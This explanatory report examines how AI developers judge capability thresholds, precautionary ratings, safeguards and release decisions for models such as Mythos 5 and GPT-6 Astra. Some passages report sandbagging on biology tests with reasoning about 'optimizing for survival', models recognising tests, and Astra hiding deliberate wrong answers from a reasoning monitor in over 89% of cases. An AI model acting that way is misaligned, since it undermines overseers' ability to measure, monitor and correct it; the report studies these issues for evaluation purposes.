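Developers also conclude that a model is below a threshold by comparing it with a stronger model already judged to be below it. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This approach saves a great deal of testing, but one judgement about the strongest model then supports the findings for several weaker ones, so an error in that judgement would affect all of them.

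### Why absence becomes harder to show

As models improve, developers can no longer rely on some tests that once reassured them. In a virology test used by several developers, experts averaged 22.1%. A model that scored well below them was probably not much use to a would-be attacker who needed expert advice. By the time of Opus 4, Anthropic regarded the test as saturated, because even its previous model had beaten the experts. Mythos 5 scored 56%. A high score doesn't show that a model can help someone make a weapon, since answering multiple-choice questions about virology is very different from doing laboratory work, but it does mean that developers can't use the test to rule out that risk. They then need harder tests and new human scores for comparison, which take time to produce. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that determining a model's status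 takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

Models may also recognise a test and perform differently because of it. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions in fields such as biology and chemistry, even when its instructions gave it no goal that would explain this. According to OpenAI, Apollo documented cases in which the model's reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo did not find this often, but it makes low scores a little harder to trust. OpenAI counts open refusals as correct answers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Without that rule, it would have underestimated GPT-5.2-thinking, which refused or gave only a cautious answer to 30% of the questions in one biology test. The rule doesn't help when a model deliberately gives a wrong answer, because that looks the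 same as not knowing the right one.

Better prompting and tools, which researchers call elicitation, can draw more ability out of a model without changing its weights. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions. Irregular restarted it each time. A less persistent tester would have recorded more failures. Irregular also tested the older GPT-5.2-thinking, using Irregular's own software to run it. That model solved all of the simulated network attacks, while the newer one solved 86%. Nobody can tell from these figures alone how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the software.

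Anthropic saw a clear effect of this kind in an RNA design task. It normally gave a model two hours, but in another version it allowed 24 hours and supplied reports of eight earlier attempts by another model, with their scores. Mythos 5 did better in that version on every measure except one. Anthropic had also found that faulty tool connections had slightly lowered some of an earlier model's scores. Errors of this sort nearly always make a model look weaker than it is.

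Most of these problems cause tests to underestimate what a model can do, so the results are best read as a lower bound, especially for the newest models, which users and testers have had the least time to explore.

### Precautionary determinations

A developer can make a precautionary determination, which treats a threshold as reached unless the evidence shows that it hasn't been. OpenAI did this for Astra in August 2026, and developers had made three other important precautionary determinations between May 2025 and February 2026.

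Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3, its higher standard of protection. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3. But its policy required the stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was far enough below a threshold, and it could not say that of Opus 4. It could rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, gave participants in the uplift trial a smaller advantage of 1.7 times and stayed under the older standard.

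Anthropic based its doubts on Opus 4's clearly better results on weapons-related tasks, and on reports from outside testers that it differed in kind from any model they had tried. It also wanted the protections ready before it was obliged to use them, and expected to need time to improve them. After releasing its previous model, it had decided to apply them to the next one even if it had not established by then that they were necessary. The tests of Opus 4 therefore supported a decision Anthropic had largely made in advance. Ho and Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, asked how the company had reached its conclusion and whether such tests measure the risk from amateurs at all.

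In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user, as High for biological and chemical weapons, though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, said the same publicly (Fortune, 2025), and a colleague called releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards "deeply irresponsible". The following month OpenAI applied the same rating to GPT-5's reasoning model.

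GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below that level in November 2025, but predicted that its models would reach it in the near future. After GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three cyber benchmarks, OpenAI said it could not be certain that the model had High cyber capability but could no longer rule it out. The model had failed every challenge in one of Irregular's tests, which involved multi-stage attacks that required planning and recovery from setbacks. That result would have been a good argument for a lower rating if the rule had required proof of danger.

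On the day of the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026). This is a stronger claim than the one in the system card. The difference matters to anyone who uses such announcements to track how dangerous models have become, because a High label can mean either that testers demonstrated the ability or only that they could not rule it out.

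The uncertainty can last a long time. In June 2026, more than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it was still difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It treated Mythos 5 as having passed. This treatment had begun as a provisional measure, but Anthropic said it would now classify such a model that way by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. By September, in the system card for Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities. Once safeguards are in place, a company has less reason to find out whether it needs them, and Anthropic says it may then analyse the question in less detail.

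Precaution has drawbacks too. Filters that block dangerous biology also block some legitimate research and use additional computing power. Companies find it easiest to be cautious about a threshold when they already have the safeguards it requires.

### A trial with 153 novices

A large trial with human participants seems the obvious way to test such assumptions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one so far in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models,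 and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The trial used models without safety filters, including Claude Opus 4 and, towards the end, GPT-5. Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards as a precaution, and OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5, so the trial is directly relevant to those decisions.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, four succeeded (5.2%), and of the 76 without, five did (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also made a post-hoc estimate, meaning one that they had not planned in advance, by combining the results of all five tasks in the study. It suggested that the models made success on a typical task about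 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals happen to end at the same figure.)

These results do not show that the models had crossed a threshold. The group with AI did slightly worse on the main outcome, and both intervals include a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model.

The trial also doesn't show that the models give novices little help, because it could easily have missed a considerable effect. If 6.6% of novices succeed without help and the true ratio is 2.62, about 17% would succeed with it, or roughly ten more people in every hundred. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were much lower, and at those rates they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a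 trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with AI models got further in 21 of the 22 tracked steps and completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. In that task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of people without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A real attacker might also get more help from the models than the participants did. Two in five participants with access never uploaded an image, although photographs of cells or equipment might have helped the model diagnose problems. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

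Opus 4 more than doubled the scores for written plans in Anthropic's study, and many models beat experts on virology questions, but novices with such models hardly ever completed the laboratory work in the trial. A model's performance on written tests is therefore a poor guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory with its help. The people who write the thresholds still have to decide whether help becomes "meaningful" when it multiplies performance by 1.2, 1.4 or 2.6.

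### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic faced a harder judgement in June 2026 over CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the wording then in force, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. The model would have to let a well-resourced team do what it could otherwise do only by recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. It still concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

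The two statements are compatible because speeding up an expert team is different from replacing an expert. But the distinction depends heavily on the threshold's wording, which Anthropic had revised the month before. Mythos 5 would arguably have met the older version's requirement of significant help to capable groups, leaving only the scale of the damage in dispute. The new version is more precise about what testers should look for, but it is also harder to meet. The timing alone doesn't show whether Anthropic changed it with this model in mind.

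The strongest evidence that a model had crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered disease. Three of the pairs included a plant disease specialist. Two of the other three pairs produced better plans than any pair with a specialist. The graders estimated that such plans would normally take 40 to 95 working days. Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

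With only six teams, luck could explain much of the result. If all the teams were equally good, generalist teams would still take the top two places one time in five. The study also didn't test whether the model can replace a specialist, which is what the threshold concerns, because every team had Mythos 5, including the specialists. Testing that would require comparing generalists who have the model with specialists who don't.

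Anthropic cited the model's weakness at coming up with new ideas and its poor recovery from serious errors as evidence against a crossing. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan they produced had critical gaps. All five chose the same broad class of agent, which doesn't suggest much originality. Reviewers also found that the model's first plans were too optimistic and that it made mistakes an expert would have to catch.

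Several results could have changed the finding. If generalists using Mythos 5 had repeatedly matched unaided specialists on problems that required new ideas, or if the model had found and repaired serious errors in its own plans, Anthropic would have had little basis for saying that the model could not replace an expert. If the specialists had kept a clear lead in a larger exercise, the company could have said with confidence that the model could not replace one. Anthropic also said that replacing world-class experts might already be possible in a few areas, but the definition does not specify whether a few are enough.

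Anthropic handled this doubt differently from the doubt about Opus 4. In 2025, it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. In 2026, it judged Mythos 5 to be near the border but still recorded the threshold as not crossed. It added filters against advanced biological research to Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, and limited the full abilities to vetted users, so its precautions did not depend only on the formal finding. But it also said that a highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for instance by stealing its weights. In September, Anthropic also placed a successor, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards.

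### Measuring the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires a different kind of evidence because it concerns the speed of progress at the company as well as a model's skills. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it. Staff who had used the model extensively found it was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR's outside tests supported the overall conclusion. In September, Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers.

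Anthropic measured the pace of progress with an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. Mythos 5 departed from the long-term trend by about as much as Mythos Preview, the company's previous best model, had. If progress had doubled in speed, Mythos 5 should have been further from the trend.

A hypothetical example shows how little time this test had to detect a change in pace. Suppose that the index normally rises by 12 points a year, and that one model is four points above the trend. If progress continues at the old pace, a model released two months later will also be about four points above it. If the pace has doubled, the second model will be about six points above. Ordinary variation between models could easily hide or produce a two-point difference. After six months at the doubled pace, the gap would have grown by six points, which is much easier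 to detect, but the finding would come half a year after the change began.

Finding the cause is harder still, since the trend alone can't show how much AI contributed. Progress might speed up because a company bought more chips or hired more people. It might also stay level while AI was making researchers twice as productive, if the remaining problems had become harder or computing power had become scarce.

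A widening gap over several models would have counted against the June finding, especially if computing power and staff had grown no faster than before. Direct evidence that Mythos 5 could do a senior researcher's job for weeks with little supervision would also have counted against it. The best evidence on the cause would come from giving similar research projects to teams with and without the model and comparing how long they took. That experiment would be expensive, and a company would have to deny some of its researchers their best tool while it ran.

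## What a crossed threshold does to a release

Once a developer finds that a model has reached a capability threshold, it has to do more before it may release the model. The reasons for releasing the model are always separate from that finding. For example, customers may want the model, a rival may have a better one, or security teams could use it to repair their software.

### Three meanings of "justified by a threshold"

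Under a typical safety framework, a developer may release a model unless the model has crossed a threshold and its safeguards fall short. A threshold can therefore bear on a release in three ways:

- The model is below the threshold. The developer may release it without the safeguards for that level.
- The model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are good enough. The developer may release it with them.
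- The model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are not good enough. The developer may not release it.

A crossed threshold blocks a release only when the safeguards fall short. Otherwise, the rules allow the company to either release the model or keep it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly says that the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, which is a separate question from whether deploying it is a good idea.

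People who say that a company released a model "because it reached the threshold" conflate three cases. They may mean that the model became good enough to sell, which is a milestone. They may mean that the company finished its safeguards, in which case the threshold made the safeguards necessary and the safeguards made the release permissible. Or they may mean that the company held back the most dangerous functions, in which case the threshold explains the restriction but not the release.

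To tell which meaning an announcement supports, a reader needs to know what level the developer assigned to the model and how the developer judged the safeguards. OpenAI gave both for Astra on 1 September 2026, when it placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and said the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. An announcement that only praises a model's abilities supports none of the three meanings.

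One release can also depend on different findings in different areas. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons, and found it below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore needed a good argument that its safeguards worked in the first two areas and that Astra lacked the ability in the third. Astra scored 78% on a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which the company said was below its indicative score for High in self-improvement. Wrongly rating Astra below High in this area would have changed little in practice, because a High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls that Astra's other ratings already required.

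### What High and Critical require

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and it must meet a security standard while developing the model. If the rating is for cyberattack capability, OpenAI also needs safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. A High rating can therefore restrict how employees use a model before its release.

OpenAI can avoid building misuse safeguards for a High model by not releasing it, but it must have safeguards to continue developing a Critical model or one it forecasts will reach that level. Keeping such a model unreleased protects the public from malicious customers, but somebody could still steal the weights, and the model could attack other systems from inside the company.

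### How a developer argues that its safeguards suffice

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts with an overall claim, such as "releasing this model to the public will not lead to a catastrophic cyberattack", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. The setting is part of the claim because a model that is safe to give to 50 vetted security teams may not be safe to release to everyone.

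OpenAI's Safeguards Reports have much the same form, although the company does not yet claim to produce full safety cases. Staff first identify the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, decide how to measure their effectiveness, and set a result the safeguards must achieve. They also assess the remaining risk and note the limits of their evidence.

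OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't do harm with a model because they cannot get the dangerous ability out of it, because monitoring will stop them in time, or because nobody with access will misuse it. For a misaligned model, OpenAI can argue that the model cannot act alone, that its values or its obedience to instructions will keep it from doing harm, that people and other models will catch it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. OpenAI needs at least one of these arguments for every plausible route to harm that it knows of, but this leaves out any route that nobody at the company has thought of.

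As models become more capable, developers have fewer arguments for releasing them. Astra spent 29 hours working out an attack on a browser without expert guidance, so OpenAI could hardly claim that the model was unable to act alone. The company had to rely instead on alignment, monitoring and limits on access.

OpenAI has also stopped testing safeguards by repeating its capability tests with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every question gets a low score, but that score doesn't show what a determined user could obtain by getting around the refusals.

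Several safeguards together make a stronger case if they fail independently. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, so 8.5% got through. Suppose a separate filter misses one attack in ten. If the two fail independently, 0.85% of attempts get past both, and someone who made 100 different attempts would have a 57% chance of at least one success. If the same prompts get past both, up to 8.5% of attempts get through, and at that rate 100 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from the filters to make shared failures less likely. Banning accounts also helps, because a user banned after ten attempts needs a new account to continue.

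### The forms a decision can take

In a full release, which suits a model below the threshold, everyone gets the model without threshold-related safeguards. In a filtered release, everyone gets the model, but refusals and filters block its dangerous functions. In a restricted release, only selected users get the model or its dangerous functions. The developer can also delay the release until its safeguards improve, or cancel it. Outsiders often can't tell a delay from a cancellation at the time, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

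A company can use several of these forms for the same model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then gave the public a filtered version and limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, this standard version refuses tasks such as creating a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the access level for approved defenders. Approved defenders still face limits. In another test, which covered a wider range of advanced cyber work, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests even with Daybreak Blue.

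Filters also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards could interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the programming interface (API) stops.

In SecureBio's tests of its biology safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. If Astra's rates held for 100,000 biology requests, 100 of them harmful, it would refuse 83 harmful requests and about 4,700 benign ones, so about 98% of its refusals would affect people with legitimate questions. Seventeen harmful requests would still get through. A stricter filter would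 catch more of them but turn away more researchers. Restricted release eases this trade-off by giving vetted researchers a more permissive version.

### GPT-6 Astra from finding to rollout

After several days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It paused any internal Astra work that did not yet meet its new controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, encrypted weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. Help Net Security stressed in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

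Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. For a model at the Critical level, the framework goes further and requires a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August, the company could answer that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical. It could also argue that its list of controls was the specification, so work that met those controls could continue. That reading is reasonable but convenient for OpenAI, which wrote the standard in the same week it had to meet it.

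On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Under the new monitoring system, staff who receive an alert about a serious security violation have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the work. Constantin drew attention to the computing power the monitoring requires, which OpenAI put at roughly 20% of that used by the activity it monitors.

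On 1 September, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI told Axios that the widely available version was coming soon but gave no date. The rollout began two days later, and OpenAI published the system card the same day. Apart from testers OpenAI had chosen, nobody outside the company could examine the detailed argument for the safeguards before the release.

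OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, but access through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, began with a limited set of organisations, and the full set of cyber filters still applied to them. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. OpenAI added a fair qualification to the system card's alignment section only on 9 September, six days after the release. It wrote that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside evidence that the model can recognise tests.

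### What OpenAI showed and who checked

OpenAI followed the steps in its framework, from the capability tests to leadership's decision. The system card includes a public summary of the Safeguards Report, without details that might help attackers. OpenAI says the full report informed the group's "recommendation" and leadership's "determination that these safeguards are sufficient". This wording suggests that the group agreed, though OpenAI doesn't explicitly say so.

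The finding that Astra was Critical depended heavily on OpenAI's own experts. They gave the model a goal, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subagents, and could supervise it only for safety and to check its results. Astra first broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the public version's protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack, and it succeeded against the public version after another 12 hours. It also completed an attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

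Irregular, the outside security company, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited the lack of a successful attack to support a lower rating, but it chose the higher one, which meant more work and restrictions. The lack of full outside confirmation is therefore not very troubling. An independent check matters more for the safeguards, because a company that wrongly finds them sufficient can release a dangerous model.

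The evidence on misuse was fairly strong. Four private firms tried to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. They could see at which stage the safeguards blocked a request, which ordinary users can't. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much forbidden help the jailbreak unlocks and how much of the model's ability survives it. OpenAI's own automated searches, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safety rules, did find new ways to get help with exploits. The company says it addressed them. The firms' results therefore don't show that no serious jailbreak exists, and OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this type.

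OpenAI found it harder to show that Astra would not cause harm on its own. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning was harder to monitor. In one test, OpenAI told each model to answer questions wrongly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra.

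The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found similar grounds for concern. In 93% of samples, Astra obeyed instructions about what its written reasoning could contain, compared with 48% for its predecessor. It could also solve much longer maths problems without writing out its reasoning. The institute concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra does so. It had limited time and could not complete tests in which the model acts as an agent, the situation that matters most here.

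These results weaken the part of OpenAI's argument that relies on monitors. If monitors can miss deliberate concealment, the company has to be more confident that the model won't attempt it. Its alignment tests support that confidence, but a model that recognises the tests might behave better in them than elsewhere. More reassuringly, Astra was following testers' instructions when it evaded the monitors, and OpenAI reported no sign that it could conceal long, difficult reasoning. When the company asked it to solve hard maths problems in secret while programming, a monitor caught it every time.

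The monitoring of customers' use also has gaps. It runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the system stops it. For some API requests, the system cannot connect the separate steps of a task or pause the task automatically. OpenAI disclosed all this and released the model anyway because it judged the remaining risk low enough, a decision its framework leaves to the company.

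### One model in two releases: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions: Claude Fable 5, which is filtered for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which is available in full only to vetted users. Because the underlying model is the same, both versions fall on the same side of any capability threshold, so Anthropic had to justify each release by its safeguards.

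The case for releasing Fable 5 depends mainly on filters, so a good jailbreak would undermine it. The case for releasing Mythos 5 depends mainly on the choice of customers, so the danger comes from a dishonest employee at an approved organisation or someone who takes over its account. Theft of the weights would defeat both, since a thief could run the model without Anthropic's filters or customer checks.

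Outsiders should be careful about inferring from a restricted release that a model has crossed a particular threshold. Anthropic reserved the strongest biological abilities for vetted users even though it had concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

OpenAI reached a similar result with a single model name and several levels of access. The difference is partly branding, but separate names make it clearer which set of safeguards a test result describes. A result for "Astra" may refer to the standard version, to Daybreak Blue or to a test version that hardly ever refuses, and these differ greatly in what they will do.

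### What binds a developer to its own rules

A company that breaks its own safety framework risks embarrassment and, in some places, now a legal penalty. The laws differ in what they require when a company releases a model.

| Law | When it applies | What it demands at release | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The largest developers must follow their published framework and publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
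| European Union, AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks; those that signed the Code of Practice also send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Duties similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

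Illinois will require audits from 2028. These could fill an important gap if the auditors can read internal documents, such as the full Safeguards Report, and compare them with what the company did.

California lets a company choose its own thresholds, and change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives developers an incentive to write cautious, general rules that they are unlikely to break. The $1 million fine is also small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes, whereas a fine of 3% of its turnover would be $600 million, or 11 days' revenue.

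OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework, not the older Preparedness Framework, as the document that meets California's requirement. The rule that halts development at the Critical level comes from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as its own approach and as going beyond current law in some cases. If OpenAI broke that rule, California might find it harder to argue that the company had failed to follow the framework the law requires. The state could still act against a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which the same law prohibits.

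The newer framework makes acceptable remaining risk a condition of release, and OpenAI must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. Companies that sign the European code accept much the same requirements. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead only if the model meets them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a much more serious threat to a developer than a $1 million fine.

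None of these laws prohibits a company from releasing a model above a set level of dangerous ability, and none requires a regulator's approval before release. New York came closest with a bill its legislature passed in 2025, which would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments replaced this ban with rules close to California's. A developer therefore still decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Regulators can punish it for hiding its reasoning or breaking its stated rules, but usually only after the model is in use.

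## Milestones that developers announce

A milestone is a level of ability that a developer announces as progress and that triggers no safeguard. The announcement can look much like a threshold finding, because both tell the public that a model can now do something it couldn't do before. Four questions help to tell what a milestone is worth:

1. Who wrote the definition? A company that writes its own can choose one it expects to meet.
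2. Did the definition come before the result? Otherwise the company can put the target wherever its model happened to land.
3. Who measured the result?
4. What follows from reaching it?

The last question affects how a reader should treat the other three. A company that finds its model has crossed a capability threshold takes on expenses and restrictions, so it has a reason to delay that finding. Announcing a milestone brings good publicity without those burdens, which gives the company a reason to claim it early. Three announcements from September 2026 differ in how well they withstand these questions.

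### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman had set the deadlines for both systems in October 2025.

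OpenAI named the milestone and set its date eleven months ahead, but the definition it used to judge itself appears in the same post as its verdict. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much direction a person may provide. It arguably covers both a system that finishes one three-day task in ten with a researcher correcting it every few hours and a system that finishes nine in ten alone.

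OpenAI mostly measured how much its staff use agents, which is easier than measuring how good the agents are. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than the humans worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. However, an agent that runs all night without making progress adds as much running time as a productive one. eWeek similarly wrote that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

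The success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes involved at least one human intervention. For example, if agents succeeded at 60 out of 100 such tasks and people intervened in 33 of those 60, the agents would have finished only 27 without help. These tasks are also shorter than the longest ones in the definition, and OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

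The claim can still be true, because interns need supervision and the definition allows for it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an outside test in November that used a higher standard. None of the six models tested on real tasks from the institute's work, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee.

OpenAI could announce the intern milestone, a substantial change in how it does research, without its requiring new safeguards. Three days before the announcement, OpenAI had rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement. The rating and the announcement are consistent because the High threshold is set at the level of a mid-career engineer, who is senior to an intern.

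### The 26% of research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic reported on 17 September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that the share was below 1% in February.

The scale Anthropic used comes from Epoch AI's "Toward an O*NET for AI R&D" (June 2026), in which Denain, Kwon and Ho divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rated how far AI automates each one. At level 0, AI adds nothing. At level 1 it is occasionally convenient, and at level 2 it speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises,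 corrects and approves. Level 5 requires little or no human involvement.

"Leads" therefore means less here than it does for a human researcher, who might choose the question as well as answer it. Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) includes this qualification, but a reader who sees only the headline could easily miss it.

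Anthropic applied the scale to its own work and called the result the R&D Automation Index. It can answer the first two questions better than OpenAI could for its intern, because outsiders had written the levels three months earlier. The third question is harder to answer, because Epoch AI had called its own ratings "quite subjective" and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for the index. A model might overrate Claude's contribution, or miss what a researcher worked out in conversation before typing a request.

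Surveying staff may not be better. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's earlier finding about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. A stronger check would be to have outside researchers rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

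The share also depends on where level 4 begins. Suppose that a quarter of the work was just below that level in February. A slight improvement would have moved all of it to level 4 and raised the share from about 1% to 26%. A much larger improvement that moved the rest of the work from level 2 to level 3 would have left the share at about 1%.

### Why the 26% did not cross a threshold

In the same month, Anthropic found that it had not reached its threshold for AI research, which requires AI to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Both findings can be true because the index measures who does the work, while the threshold concerns how fast models improve.

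A rough calculation shows how loosely the two are connected. Raj reported that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above in August. Treat the index as shares of working time, with 26% led by Claude, 64% done in collaboration and 10% below that. Suppose that Claude makes the work it leads five times as fast and the collaborative work one and a half times as fast. The time needed for the same research is then:

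0.26/5 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10 = 0.58 of the original

Research would run about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. If Claude instead made the collaborative work twice as fast, the total time would fall to 0.47 of the original and research would run 2.1 times as fast. Claude leads 26% of the work in both cases. Faster research may not improve models at the same rate, because experiments also need computing power.

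Anthropic's other statements from those weeks fit the first case better. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

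Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, its policy calls for safeguards that the company must defend in a Risk Report. Nothing in the policy depends on the index, so a rise to 50% or 80% would not require the company to do anything.

An outside review soon cast doubt on the September finding. At Anthropic's invitation, METR had spent months examining internal data and interviewing staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's conclusion, published on 5 November, that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. According to Globaia, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

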